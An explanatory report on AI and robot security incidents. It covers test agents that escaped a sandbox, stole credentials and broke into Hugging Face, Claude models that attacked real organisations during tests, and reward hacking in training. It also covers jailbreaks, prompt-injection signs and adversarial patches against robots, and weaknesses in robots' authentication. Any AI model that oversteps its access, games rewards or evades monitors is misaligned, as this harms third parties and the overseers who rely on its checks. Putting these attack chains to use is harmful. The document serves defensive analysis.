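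According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the trouble began in May, when an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note in the package store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which they could do because OpenAI had given them all the same credential. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used a flaw in the store to gain administrator rights.

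A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the store. Responders then discovered the administrator access, rebuilt the store, blocked the route the agents had used and withdrew the shared credential from new work. The tests resumed on 7 July.

A day later, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their exercises and searched for a way in. One agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. All the credentials gave permission to change files on the platform. On 11 July an agent uploaded a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process uploaded datasets automatically, and this one made a server disclose its passwords. Later that day another malicious dataset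 made the servers run the agents' commands. The agents gained administrator rights across several clusters of machines less than 13 hours after they began running code in one server process.

By 13 July the agents had run code in 41 of the processes that handle datasets, collected credentials for cloud accounts, the private network and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host there), and verified that its container images and published packages were clean (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). According to the company's later timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the exercises.

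Two of the agents' actions came close to an attack on other people's software. The agents modified a private source repository at Hugging Face and started its automated build checks, but the change never went into a release. They also replaced a trusted container image in the cache of OpenAI's package store with one of their own, though OpenAI found no sign that any computer ran it. If a robot maker's build server fetched such a replacement, the robot maker could ship it to every robot without noticing.

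OpenAI's process failed in several ways. The agents shared a credential, staff let the test continue after the June alarm, and the managers responsible for incidents did not understand how important the agents' message board was. The exercises were also partly to blame, because they included 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from that group.

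The models' behaviour was a separate failure. They were told to exploit a flaw but tried to steal the answer instead, and a better sandbox would have contained this tendency without removing it. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program it could not see. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit.

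### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure came on 21 July. On 30 July another AI company, Anthropic, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In August it found a fourth case, dating from January, that its first search had missed. In September it examined the models' behaviour in more depth in an alignment assessment.

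All four incidents happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a model had to break into a target computer and retrieve secret text. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. It also wasn't told which systems it was allowed to attack. These were failures of process, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended.

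Claude Mythos 5 did the most to reach outside systems. It found an email provider that PyPI had not blocked, registered an account and published three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

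A model that has been told it is in a simulation has some reason to treat a realistic website as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first explained the incidents this way and described them as closer to operational failures. It changed its mind after restarting the models from points partway through the incidents with altered evidence. If an honest mistake had caused the attack, clearer signs that the systems were real should have stopped it. These signs made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the task history were much more likely to conclude that they came from real systems.

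Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Opus 4.7 made a different error, recognising that the company was real but assuming it was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

A separate incident, which involved no configuration error, supports the distinction between process and judgement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model still took unauthorised actions. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

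The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents led to stolen credentials, copied data and deleted records, and neither company reported an injury or damage to a machine. But robot developers install packages from PyPI and download models from Hugging Face every day, and someone who wanted to cause physical harm could use the same routes.

### Signed models

To sign a model file, its developer computes a hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters even one weight, and uses a private key to turn the hash into a signature. A robot with the matching public key can check signatures but cannot create them. If the developer uses a message authentication code instead, every robot that checks an update must hold the same secret key, so a thief who takes one robot apart could forge updates that the others would accept.

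Signature checks would have stopped the replacement container image at OpenAI if the makers of the original had signed it and the computers had rejected images without that signature. They would also have exposed the fake OpenAI repository to users who required OpenAI's signature. They would not have stopped the PyPI package, because Mythos 5 published it from its own account and could have signed it too.

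As with signed demonstrations, a signature on a model shows where it came from and that it has not been altered since signing. It does not show that the model behaves well, because a developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data would still sign the model with the backdoor in it.

Signatures also fail if the key is stolen or the check is faulty. On 13 July OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package store used to sign its access tokens and forged an administrator's token, which the store accepted. In June, a flaw in the store had let them, without the key, exchange a token with an invalid signature for a valid token.

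### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists every component of a product, with its version and often its hash. For an AI product, it can also list the base model and training datasets. When the LeRobot flaw became public, a company with up-to-date lists could have searched them for version 0.5.1 or earlier and known within minutes which robots to disconnect. The owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's package could have found it the same way once they knew its name.

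A list speeds up the response but does not block attacks, and it would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face or any of Anthropic's incidents. It also cannot reveal a flaw that nobody has reported, or a backdoor in a model that is listed under its correct name.

### Reproducible builds

If a build is reproducible, two people who start from the same source code and tools get bit-for-bit identical files. A company can then have someone else rebuild its software and compare hashes. A difference suggests something changed the files on the build server or afterwards. If the container image that OpenAI's agents replaced had been reproducible, a rebuild would have exposed the substitute.

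The comparison would not have caught the agents' change to Hugging Face's source code, because a rebuild includes whatever is in the source. Someone has to review such a change before it is merged.

Trained weights are much harder to reproduce than ordinary software because computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ comes to 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 comes to 1. Training divides sums among many processors, which may combine their results in a different order each time, and the differences grow over thousands of steps. A robot maker can usually rebuild the package around a model, but it can seldom repeat its supplier's training to check that the weights came from the stated data.

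### Separate credentials

In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in five countries issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a guide to using AI agents (CISA, 2026). According to CyberScoop, the guidance recommends that each agent have its own verified identity and short-lived credentials, and that a human approve high-impact actions.

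Separate credentials would probably have done the most to limit the damage at Hugging Face. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a single shared credential had the highest administrative rights. If each server process had instead had a credential that worked only for its own job, the agents could have taken over a process without gaining control of the clusters. Short-lived credentials might also have expired before the agents found them in public datasets.

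Withdrawing the shared credential had a smaller effect at OpenAI. The company did so on 5 and 6 July, but within days the agents had built a new message board from folder names in the package store. A stolen credential also works for anyone who has it until it expires or somebody notices unusual use.

### Isolated test networks

Isolating the test environments from the internet would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, and the open connection was easy to find. Before each test, an engineer could have tried to open an outside website from inside the environment. If the page loaded, the test should not have started.

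OpenAI's environment would have passed that check because it blocked direct internet access, but the agents escaped through flaws in a permitted service, Artifactory. Willison (2026) noted that the release notes for a repaired version of Artifactory credit OpenAI with reporting eight vulnerabilities. A sandbox's security therefore depends on every service it can reach. OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment, put high-risk code in virtual machines and added two separate layers of network controls, so a single flaw should no longer be enough for an agent to escape.

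A robot maker that tests agents also needs to keep its robots off the test network, because an agent that escapes onto that network could otherwise reach machines that move. Isolation does not change how a model would behave after release, though. The outside investigators of the OpenAI incident, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, warned that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

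### The October 2026 guidance

In October 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and a standards centre at the US Department of Commerce issued voluntary guidance on testing advanced AI models. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the guidance calls for layered technical controls, monitoring from outside the test environment, independent auditors and a policy on when to shut a test down. The guidance also recommends involving executives more closely in decisions to pause or restart a project.

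A shutdown policy would have mattered most on 27 June, when OpenAI's staff had an alarm with a confirmed source but no rule required them to stop. OpenAI has since adopted such a policy. Its teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

The guidance also tells testers to search their systems for hidden messages and for anything that would let an agent regain access. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access. A thorough search after 13 July could have prevented that, but OpenAI did not yet know there was anything to look for.

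The agencies warn against relying solely on other AI systems for monitoring. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that AI companies rely on them almost entirely, because there is too much data for people to read. OpenAI says that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Anthropic ran a similar test on its own incidents, using new monitors that review the reasoning after the event. They caught every incident tested except the PyPI attack, which was missed because the monitor treated Mythos 5's repeated statements that its surroundings were simulated as true.

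## Misleading objects, signs and instructions

An attacker can cause a robot's model to make a wrong decision by changing the images, sounds or text it receives, without tampering with its training data, files or software. For example, the attacker could place a specially printed pattern in front of the camera, put up a sign that the model treats as an instruction, or phrase a harmful request so that the model complies.

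Such attacks have become more dangerous as general-purpose models control robots more directly. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia et al., 2026) describes how language models first chose among ready-made robot skills, then wrote programs for robots, and in 2026 began to issue low-level movement commands. With fewer layers of ordinary software between the model and the motors, a misread sign can affect the robot's movements more directly.

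### Small changes that add up

An adversarial input is an ordinary input, x, plus a change, δ, that an attacker has computed to cause an error. In AttackVLA, Li and colleagues define it as

x̂ = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the size of the change, p for the way of measuring it, and ε for the largest size allowed. If p is infinity, the size is the largest change to any single pixel value. With ε = 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no pixel value changes by more than 1% of the full range, and a person would hardly notice.

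A change this small can have a large effect because an image contains so many numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. Suppose a model multiplies each number by a weight of plus or minus 0.001 and adds up the results to get a score. Random noise of 0.01 per number mostly cancels out, shifting the score by about 0.004. But an attacker who knows the weights can raise or lower each number by 0.01 so that every change moves the score in the same direction, shifting it by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. A real network is more complicated than a single sum, but an attacker can calculate how its output responds to each number and make many small changes in the harmful direction.

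Someone near a robot can print a patch and leave it in view of the robot's camera, even though they cannot adjust individual pixels in the camera image. The patch alters only a small part of the image, but it can alter that part completely.

### Patches against robot arms

Li and colleagues tried six published attacks on three vision-language-action models in the simulated LIBERO tasks. RoboGCG adds text to the instruction, and the other five alter the image. The table gives average attack success rates.

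| Attack | Counts as a success if | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | Task fails | 100% | 39% | Could not run |
| UPA | Task fails | 94% | 44% | Could not run |
| TMA | Task fails | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| FreezeVLA | Arm stays still | 95% | 73% | 60% |
| RoboGCG | Arm stays still | 79% | 7% | 0% |
| PGD | Arm stays still | 17% | 20% | 2% |

OpenVLA, one of the first open-source models of this kind, failed almost every task under the three attacks designed to make it fail. The newer π0-fast failed much less often. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models encode movements. OpenVLA divides each of the seven numbers that describe a movement into 256 steps and predicts them like words, while π0-fast uses a more compact code. Their explanation is plausible, but the models also differ in other ways, and no experiment isolated the effect of the encoding.

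Ordinary failures may account for some of the lower figures, as in the backdoor tests. When Li and colleagues ran backdoored copies of the same models without a trigger, OpenVLA failed about 8–12% of tasks, SpatialVLA 39–43% and π0-fast 22–25%. The attacks on OpenVLA clearly worked, but TMA's 25% failure rate on π0-fast is about what one would expect with no attack, even if the copies are slightly worse than the originals. The same is true of the results of UADA and UPA on SpatialVLA.

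The same doubt applies to the test on a real arm. The team printed the TMA patch and put it on the table in front of a Franka arm running π0-fast. The arm then failed 42.5% of its tasks, in one case crashing into a rubbish bin. The team did not report how often the arm failed without the patch. A backdoored copy of the model on the same arm failed 40% of the time with no trigger present, so the patch may have made little difference.

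The missing practice is adversarial testing. A developer who ran these six attacks before release would learn that OpenVLA is unfit for any place where a stranger could put up a patch, and that FreezeVLA can still immobilise π0-fast. But a good result applies only to the attacks the developer tried. UADA and UPA could not run on π0-fast because they depend on how OpenVLA encodes movements, and an attacker could design a new attack for π0-fast's newer encoding.

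### Why models confuse surroundings with orders

Prompt injection requires only words, not a computed pattern. A language model receives a sequence of tokens (pieces of text or image) and computes the probability of the next one. The developer's safety rules, the user's instruction and the writing on a nearby wall all end up in that one sequence, and the model applies the same arithmetic to all of it. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to prioritize some parts over others, but the markers are tokens too, and the priority is a learned tendency that the right words can overcome.

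In ordinary software, a programmer can prevent this by fixing a database command in advance and passing the customer's name to it separately, so that nothing typed in the name field can become a command. Language models have no such separate input for data. Ma and colleagues trace prompt injection to this lack of strict isolation between safety rules and outside text, and *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) says it happens because language models can't reliably tell data from instructions.

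Filters that look for suspicious text help, but Brauchler (2025), in *When Guardrails Arent Enough*, calls them statistical measures that offer no hard guarantee. Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious signs and an attacker tries 100 different ones. If each sign's chance of getting through is independent of the others, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

A robot also can't ignore all the text around it. A delivery robot should heed a wet-floor sign, even though its owner did not write the sign and cannot vouch for it. Separating trusted from untrusted input therefore means deciding what each source may change. A designer could let any sign slow or stop the robot but let only the operator give it a new destination or a higher speed. Vandals could still stop the robot with a fake sign, but they could not use one to send it into someone.

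*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes two routes for an injection. An attacker can alter the task instruction before it reaches the robot, for instance in a compromised task queue, or place text where the robot will see it. Only altering the instruction requires access to the company's computers.

### Signs for drones and cars

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested how well signs can redirect vehicles that use a model to process images and text and make decisions. Simply showing the model an order often failed. One driving model still stopped for pedestrians crossing the road when a sign told it to keep going. Another sign failed in one set of colours but worked in a different set with the same wording.

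The team therefore used a program to search for effective words, and then for the colours, size and position that made them work best. It tested each candidate on many images, so that a sign would also work in views the attacker had not foreseen. The attacker must be able to query the model and must know the standing instructions its maker gave it, but does not need access to its internal workings.

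On images the program had not used in its search, signs aimed at GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded 71% of the time in a drone-landing task, 91% in a task where a drone had to pick out a particular car, and 82% in driving. Without a sign, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in at most 2% of cases. InternVL, a smaller open model, followed the signs in 51–67% of cases, but it also gave the attacker's answer in 15–33% of cases without a sign, so the signs had less effect on it. Burbano and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-4o reading text better.

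UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) reports that, on the images used in the search, well-chosen words in plain black and white misled GPT-4o in about a quarter of landings. With optimised colours and placement, the same method misled it in 73%. The researchers do not fully understand why appearance made such a difference.

Some of these signs were false labels rather than orders. In the search task, the drone had to find a police car, and the attacker put police lettering on a civilian car, which might also deceive a person. The landing sign was also a false label. In a flight simulator, a drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris, and without a sign it always chose the clear one. When the team put a sign on the other roof marking it as safe, the drone went there in 92% of runs, even as its height, its viewing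 angle and the light changed.

In the test closest to real traffic, a small robotic car faced another vehicle in a university corridor, so the correct decision was to stop. GPT-4o's output was to proceed in 4% of images without a sign, 88% with a printed sign on the vehicle ahead, and 93% with the sign beside it. InternVL's rates under the same conditions were 17%, 54% and 42%. The designers had given the sign the same standing as the camera's view of an obstacle. GPT-4o's explanation included the risk that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as a reason to think it was safe.

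### Robot dogs

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 changed the behaviour of a Unitree Go2 robot dog using only the robot's camera and microphone (Antipov, 2026, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*). Google's Gemini Robotics models selected the robot's actions. Phrases spoken nearby could make it behave more aggressively. In another demonstration, its behaviour changed noticeably when the team showed it a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump.

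BT6 also found that the dog's software included a skill named attack_people() and a command to switch off obstacle avoidance. Antipov gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows only that the attack is possible. If a model can call functions like these, it has too much authority, and an attacker can use that authority through text in a QR code. A dog that inspects pipes needs neither function, and removing them would protect bystanders even from a new injection that filters miss.

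In a more extreme case, described in *Skynet Starter Kit*, Qu, Xu and Xiao injected prompts into the AI agent built into Unitree's robots and gained root-level control, which let them run any program on the robot's computer. An agent that chooses movements does not need that level of access.

The other demonstration took place at a security conference in Taiwan. The security company VicOne had trained a robot dog to take up a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to draw a heart with its paws when it saw a smiling woman. According to iThome (2026), a Taiwanese technology news site, the dog threw punches after a researcher covered the woman's picture with a flyer bearing words about combat and hostility in large bold type. VicOne sells security for robots, trained the model itself and did not say how many trials it ran. It is also unclear whether the dog treated the words as an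 order. The model had learned to link images of fighting with punching, and text about fighting may have looked more like the boxer than the woman.

### Persuading a robot to do harm

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the person giving the robot its instructions. The best-known early method is RoboPAIR, which Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues published in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024). One language model writes a prompt, the robot's model responds, and a judging model scores the response. The first model then rewrites the prompt until the robot's model complies with the harmful request. A further check confirms that the robot can carry out the resulting commands, because it accepts only certain function calls and can't act on a text description of an attack.

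Attackers can also mislead robots simply by rewording a request. The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* describes robots that rejected an order to hit someone but complied with harmful requests presented as film dialogue. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for an explosive device.

Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models from 2026 five harmful instructions with almost no adversarial prompting. The tasks included putting a can of compressed air on a burner, a lithium power bank in water and a screwdriver in a toaster. When users asked in text how to do these things, the models refused 73% of the time. When the same models controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused only 18–25% of the time, depending on how they issued commands to it. Telling the models what the objects were did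 not make them refuse more often.

The results on a physical robot were similar. Six models controlling the position of the robot's grippers refused in 18% of 612 trials. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused every request in text and none on the real robot. Sun and colleagues found several causes in the transcripts. Some models misidentified the objects, while others named the object but did not mention what could go wrong. In 174 runs where a model complied with the burner task, it never mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cite those dangers in text.

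*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on harmless-sounding requests in hazardous scenes, such as putting a knife away when the only free space is a child's toy box. The share of unsafe actions rose from 14% in chat to 47% when the models controlled a simulated arm. The three models with openly available weights accounted for the increase, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, going from 2% to 80%. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Fable 5.2 showed no measurable increase. In Sun and colleagues' tests, by contrast, every model, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, refused less often when it controlled a robot.

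The two studies measured different things, which may explain some of the disagreement. Sun and colleagues counted how often models refused five requests, each worded only one way. Alt counted unsafe actions in eleven tasks and made sure the model always had access to the information revealing the hazard. It is too early to conclude that closed models are safe when controlling a robot, or that all models lose their caution.

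Alt also tested what happens when an operator insists. After a refusal, a scripted operator reassured the model, then claimed authority, then complained about the consequences of refusing, without adding any information about the hazard. Models dropped their refusals about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. In 73% of the episodes that ended in an unsafe action, the model's output had already identified the hazard.

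A developer who tests refusals only in chat would miss most of these failures, so testing has to include the finished robot, with testers who lie to it and pressure it. The results also show why a robot's user shouldn't have the authority to talk it out of a safety limit. If the limit exists only as a sentence in the model's instructions, the user may be able to persuade the model to ignore it.

### Harm rates by type of task

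RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm, is the broadest test so far of current models controlling a robot arm. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces a safety monitor of the same name, used RoboRisk to test six leading models and reported harm rates of 9% to 77%. That range combines simulated and real-arm results. Gemini 4 Argon caused harm in 9% of its 276 simulated runs, and Grok 4.7 did so in 10 of its 13 runs on the real arm (77%).

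The tasks fall into five types. Some are harmful in themselves, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water. In others, the request is acceptable but the obvious way to carry it out is dangerous, for instance because the arm would move a full cup over a laptop. A hazard may also appear partway through, as when a hand reaches into the basket where the arm is about to put a knife. The last two types place an injected instruction in the scene or require the model to remember an earlier warning, such as one about an allergy. The table gives harm rates without the monitor.

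| Model | Harmful request | Dangerous route | Sudden hazard | Injected instruction | Earlier warning | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | | | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11% | 32% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15% | 52% | 9% | 3% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83% | 71% | 78% | 0% | 38% | 61% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2% | 22% | 18% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| **Real arm** | | | | | | |
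| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 13 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 10 of 13 |

"Harm" in this test includes situations that would probably have led to damage, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. In some types of task, trying to grasp the hazardous object also counts. Trials with the real arm used silicone knives and a mannequin in place of a person. Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Luna also caused some harm that had nothing to do with judgement, by moving the arm so erratically that it struck the table. Zhu and colleagues kept Luna off the real arm after preliminary trials to protect the operators.

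In simulation, the stronger models usually recognised harmful requests. They had the most trouble planning a safe way to carry out an acceptable request, which they seldom did without explicit safety rules. An attacker could exploit this without injecting or disguising anything, for example by putting a laptop in the way and asking for a drink.

The injected instructions succeeded only once in 154 runs, when GPT-6.1 Sol read an instruction on a tablet screen to put a knife in a person's hand and picked up the knife instead of the ketchup. That is far below the rates Burbano and colleagues achieved with GPT-4o, and newer models may well be better at ignoring such text. But the notes in RoboRisk were fixed messages, some of them crude claims that somebody had disabled the safety checks, and Burbano and colleagues' unoptimised signs often failed too. Until someone repeats the search for effective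 words and colours on current models, the low rate is evidence of resistance only to unoptimised attacks.

The models' caution around people also kept some rates down. On the real robot arm, every model except Grok 4.7 declined to move a cleaver around a mannequin's hand or to bring the mannequin a knife. When the team replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models started work at once. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in rules cause the refusals. Refusing avoids harm, but a company whose robot won't work near people will be tempted to switch the caution off.

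### Distance, light, movement and other sensors

Attacks that use words should lose less of their effect outside the laboratory than attacks that use patterns, because words only have to be legible, while a printed pattern has to reach the camera with its colours and proportions mostly intact. The experiments are consistent with this, though they did not test it directly. The printed patch had no clear effect on π0-fast, whereas the printed signs misled GPT-4o in both good and poor light.

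Text is harder to read from a distance. *When Prompts Control Robots* inserts malicious text directly into the robot's list of observations, without using a camera, and therefore describes its success rates as an upper bound. In the corridor, Burbano and colleagues used real printed signs and varied their position, but viewing distances are much shorter in a corridor than on a road.

A moving vehicle has more chances to detect a mistake because it can take several images of the same sign. Burbano and colleagues' driving results come from photographs of roads, and their corridor results come from separate images taken by the car's camera. Suppose a car acts on a decision only if three images in a row support it. If errors were independent, a sign that misleads the model in 88% of images would succeed 68% of the time (0.88³), and one that works in 54% of images would succeed 16% of the time.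 But the same sign appears in all three images, so the errors are probably correlated, and the protection would be weaker than these figures suggest.

Attackers can deceive other sensors too. Burbano and colleagues cite earlier attacks on vehicles that used dirt-like patterns on the road to mislead lane detection, false laser returns to simulate obstacles, and 3D-printed objects to confuse perception. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists an attack, tested on a real robot, that feeds false signals to the sensors of vision-language-action models. Outside laboratories, false satellite navigation signals have affected more than 800 flights at Indian airports, VicOne's chief executive told iThome, although those attacks did not target AI models.

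Consistently deceiving two kinds of sensor at once is harder than deceiving one. In the corridor, a distance sensor that could apply the brakes itself would have stopped the car regardless of the sign. It would not have helped the drone that followed the wrong car, because nothing was in the drone's way. It also would not help if its readings were only another input to the model, since GPT-4o told the car to proceed even after identifying the risk of a collision.

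## Weak passwords, open networks and unpatched machines

An attacker who can send commands to a robot doesn't need to deceive its model. Motor controllers act on any valid command that reaches them, whether it comes from the model, the owner's phone or a stranger's laptop.

### How a command reaches the motors

*A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a phone app usually sends commands to a robot. The app can send a command to the maker's cloud service, which relays it over the internet, or send it straight to the robot by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. The direct connection responds faster and works without internet access. Either way, a program on the robot can pass the command to the motor controllers without involving the AI model, so a check on the model's plans would not catch a forged command.

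Four protections keep strangers off these routes. Authentication verifies who is sending a command, and authorisation checks whether that sender may give it to that robot. Encryption stops other people from reading messages and, together with a message authentication code, from changing them unnoticed. Signed updates keep out software the maker did not approve. A gap in any one of these protections can be enough to let an attacker take over the robot.

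### No login on the Vision 60

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a rugged four-legged robot made by Ghost Robotics. In July 2026, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, described three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's control app in its advisory *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026).

One was that the robot's control page required no login. Anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi network could open the page, watch through the cameras, steer the robot, change its sensor settings and operate its emergency stop. An attacker would have to be in radio range and join that network first, so a secret Wi-Fi password gives some protection. But it is the only barrier, and anyone who has connected to the robot before may know it.

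Another flaw let someone with a modified app join an operator's active session without the operator noticing. The last flaw, a lack of cryptographic protection on the link between operator and robot, has the clearest consequences for safety. An attacker on the same network could disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control. If the robot then headed towards someone, a stop command sent over that link would never arrive. A stop button on the robot's body would still work if it did not depend on the same software.

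INCIBE reported no fix and no known exploitation. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a review of robot flaws by the news site Modern Robotics & A.I., still listed no fix on 4 December. The fix would be to require a login for every session and an authentication code on every message.

### One Shark vacuum commanding another

Each of Shark's connected vacuums authenticated itself to a cloud service run by Amazon with a digital certificate, a signed file that proves a device's identity. But SharkNinja, the manufacturer, had not restricted each certificate to the vacuum that carried it. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that a certificate copied from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same region of Amazon's cloud. The service checked that the certificate belonged to a genuine Shark vacuum, but not whether that vacuum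 was allowed to command others. A penetration tester quoted by Rogerson (2026), in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, called this a classic failure to separate authentication from authorisation.

The researcher who found the flaw, known as tokay0, took over only vacuums he had bought himself. He also watched one cloud region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 of those devices (44%) replied to a harmless probe. These figures estimate how many vacuums were exposed. There is no public evidence that criminals attacked any of them.

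A vacuum cleaner is too light to do much bodily harm, so its owner mainly risked the theft of camera images, a map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. The same error in a heavier machine would be more serious, because one stolen certificate gives access to a whole fleet. CISA's *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025) covers robot lawnmowers and vacuums that someone within Bluetooth range could take over until their owners updated the app and the firmware (the device's built-in software).

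SharkNinja fixed its flaw on 20 July 2026. The change was to permissions in the cloud, so owners had nothing to install.

### A chain of gaps in Unitree's G1

On 27 August 2026, security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take full control of the computer that drives the movements of the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's humanoid robot. One attack starts from the robot's network, while the other starts within Bluetooth range and combines several weaknesses, as The Hacker News describes in *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026).

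The robot accepted the opening messages of its set-up procedure from any nearby device, without Bluetooth pairing. To continue, an attacker needed that robot's secret key. Unitree's cloud service supplied the key to anyone with a Unitree account, because it checked that the account was valid but not that the robot belonged to that account. The key gave access to the robot's Wi-Fi set-up program, where a programming error let the attacker run their own code.

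Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. He says the check stops the attack as he demonstrated it, but that someone who already has a robot's key, or an account linked to the robot, could still get past it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), the public record of the Bluetooth flaw, lists all firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme says that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack, but he has not tested it.

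Laflamme also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another G1 within range. He tried this with two robots in one room, so it is unclear how far such an attack would spread among robots that move around, lose their connection or run different versions.

### One key for every Go2

In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied Unitree's Go2 robot dog. They found that its phone app encrypted set-up messages, including the owner's Wi-Fi password, with the same key for every robot and every copy of the app. The encryption therefore didn't protect these messages from anyone who had that key.

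Suppose an attacker needs two days to extract a key. If 10,000 robots share that key, extracting it exposes all of them, whereas if each robot has its own key, the attacker has to repeat the work for every robot.

Every set-up session also opened with the same greeting, so an attacker could replay it. A challenge-response procedure prevents this. The robot sends a fresh random number, r, and the phone returns MAC(r, k), an authentication code computed from r and a secret key, k. A recorded answer is useless the next time because r has changed. This works only if k is different for each robot.

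The app also accepted any certificate from any server when it connected to the cloud, so an attacker on the network could pose as Unitree's cloud service. The app would then encrypt its messages properly but send them to the attacker.

The Go2 also lacked protection against altered firmware. Someone with a USB connection could copy or replace the robot's software, and the robot would run the replacement. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. A small program that nobody can change checks the signature of the next program before starting it, and each program then checks the next until the whole system is running. Without these checks, the owner has no reliable way to tell whether a second-hand or repaired robot still runs the maker's software.

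A signature alone doesn't stop an attacker from reinstalling an old signed version with a known flaw, so Huang and colleagues also recommend protection against rollback. The robot can store the lowest version number it will accept and raise that number after each security fix.

### Mistakes that recur

Huang and colleagues call their ten findings the "Ten Sins". Only one concerns the AI model, which refused inappropriate requests in English but complied with them in Chinese. Most of the other nine have counterparts in other companies' products.

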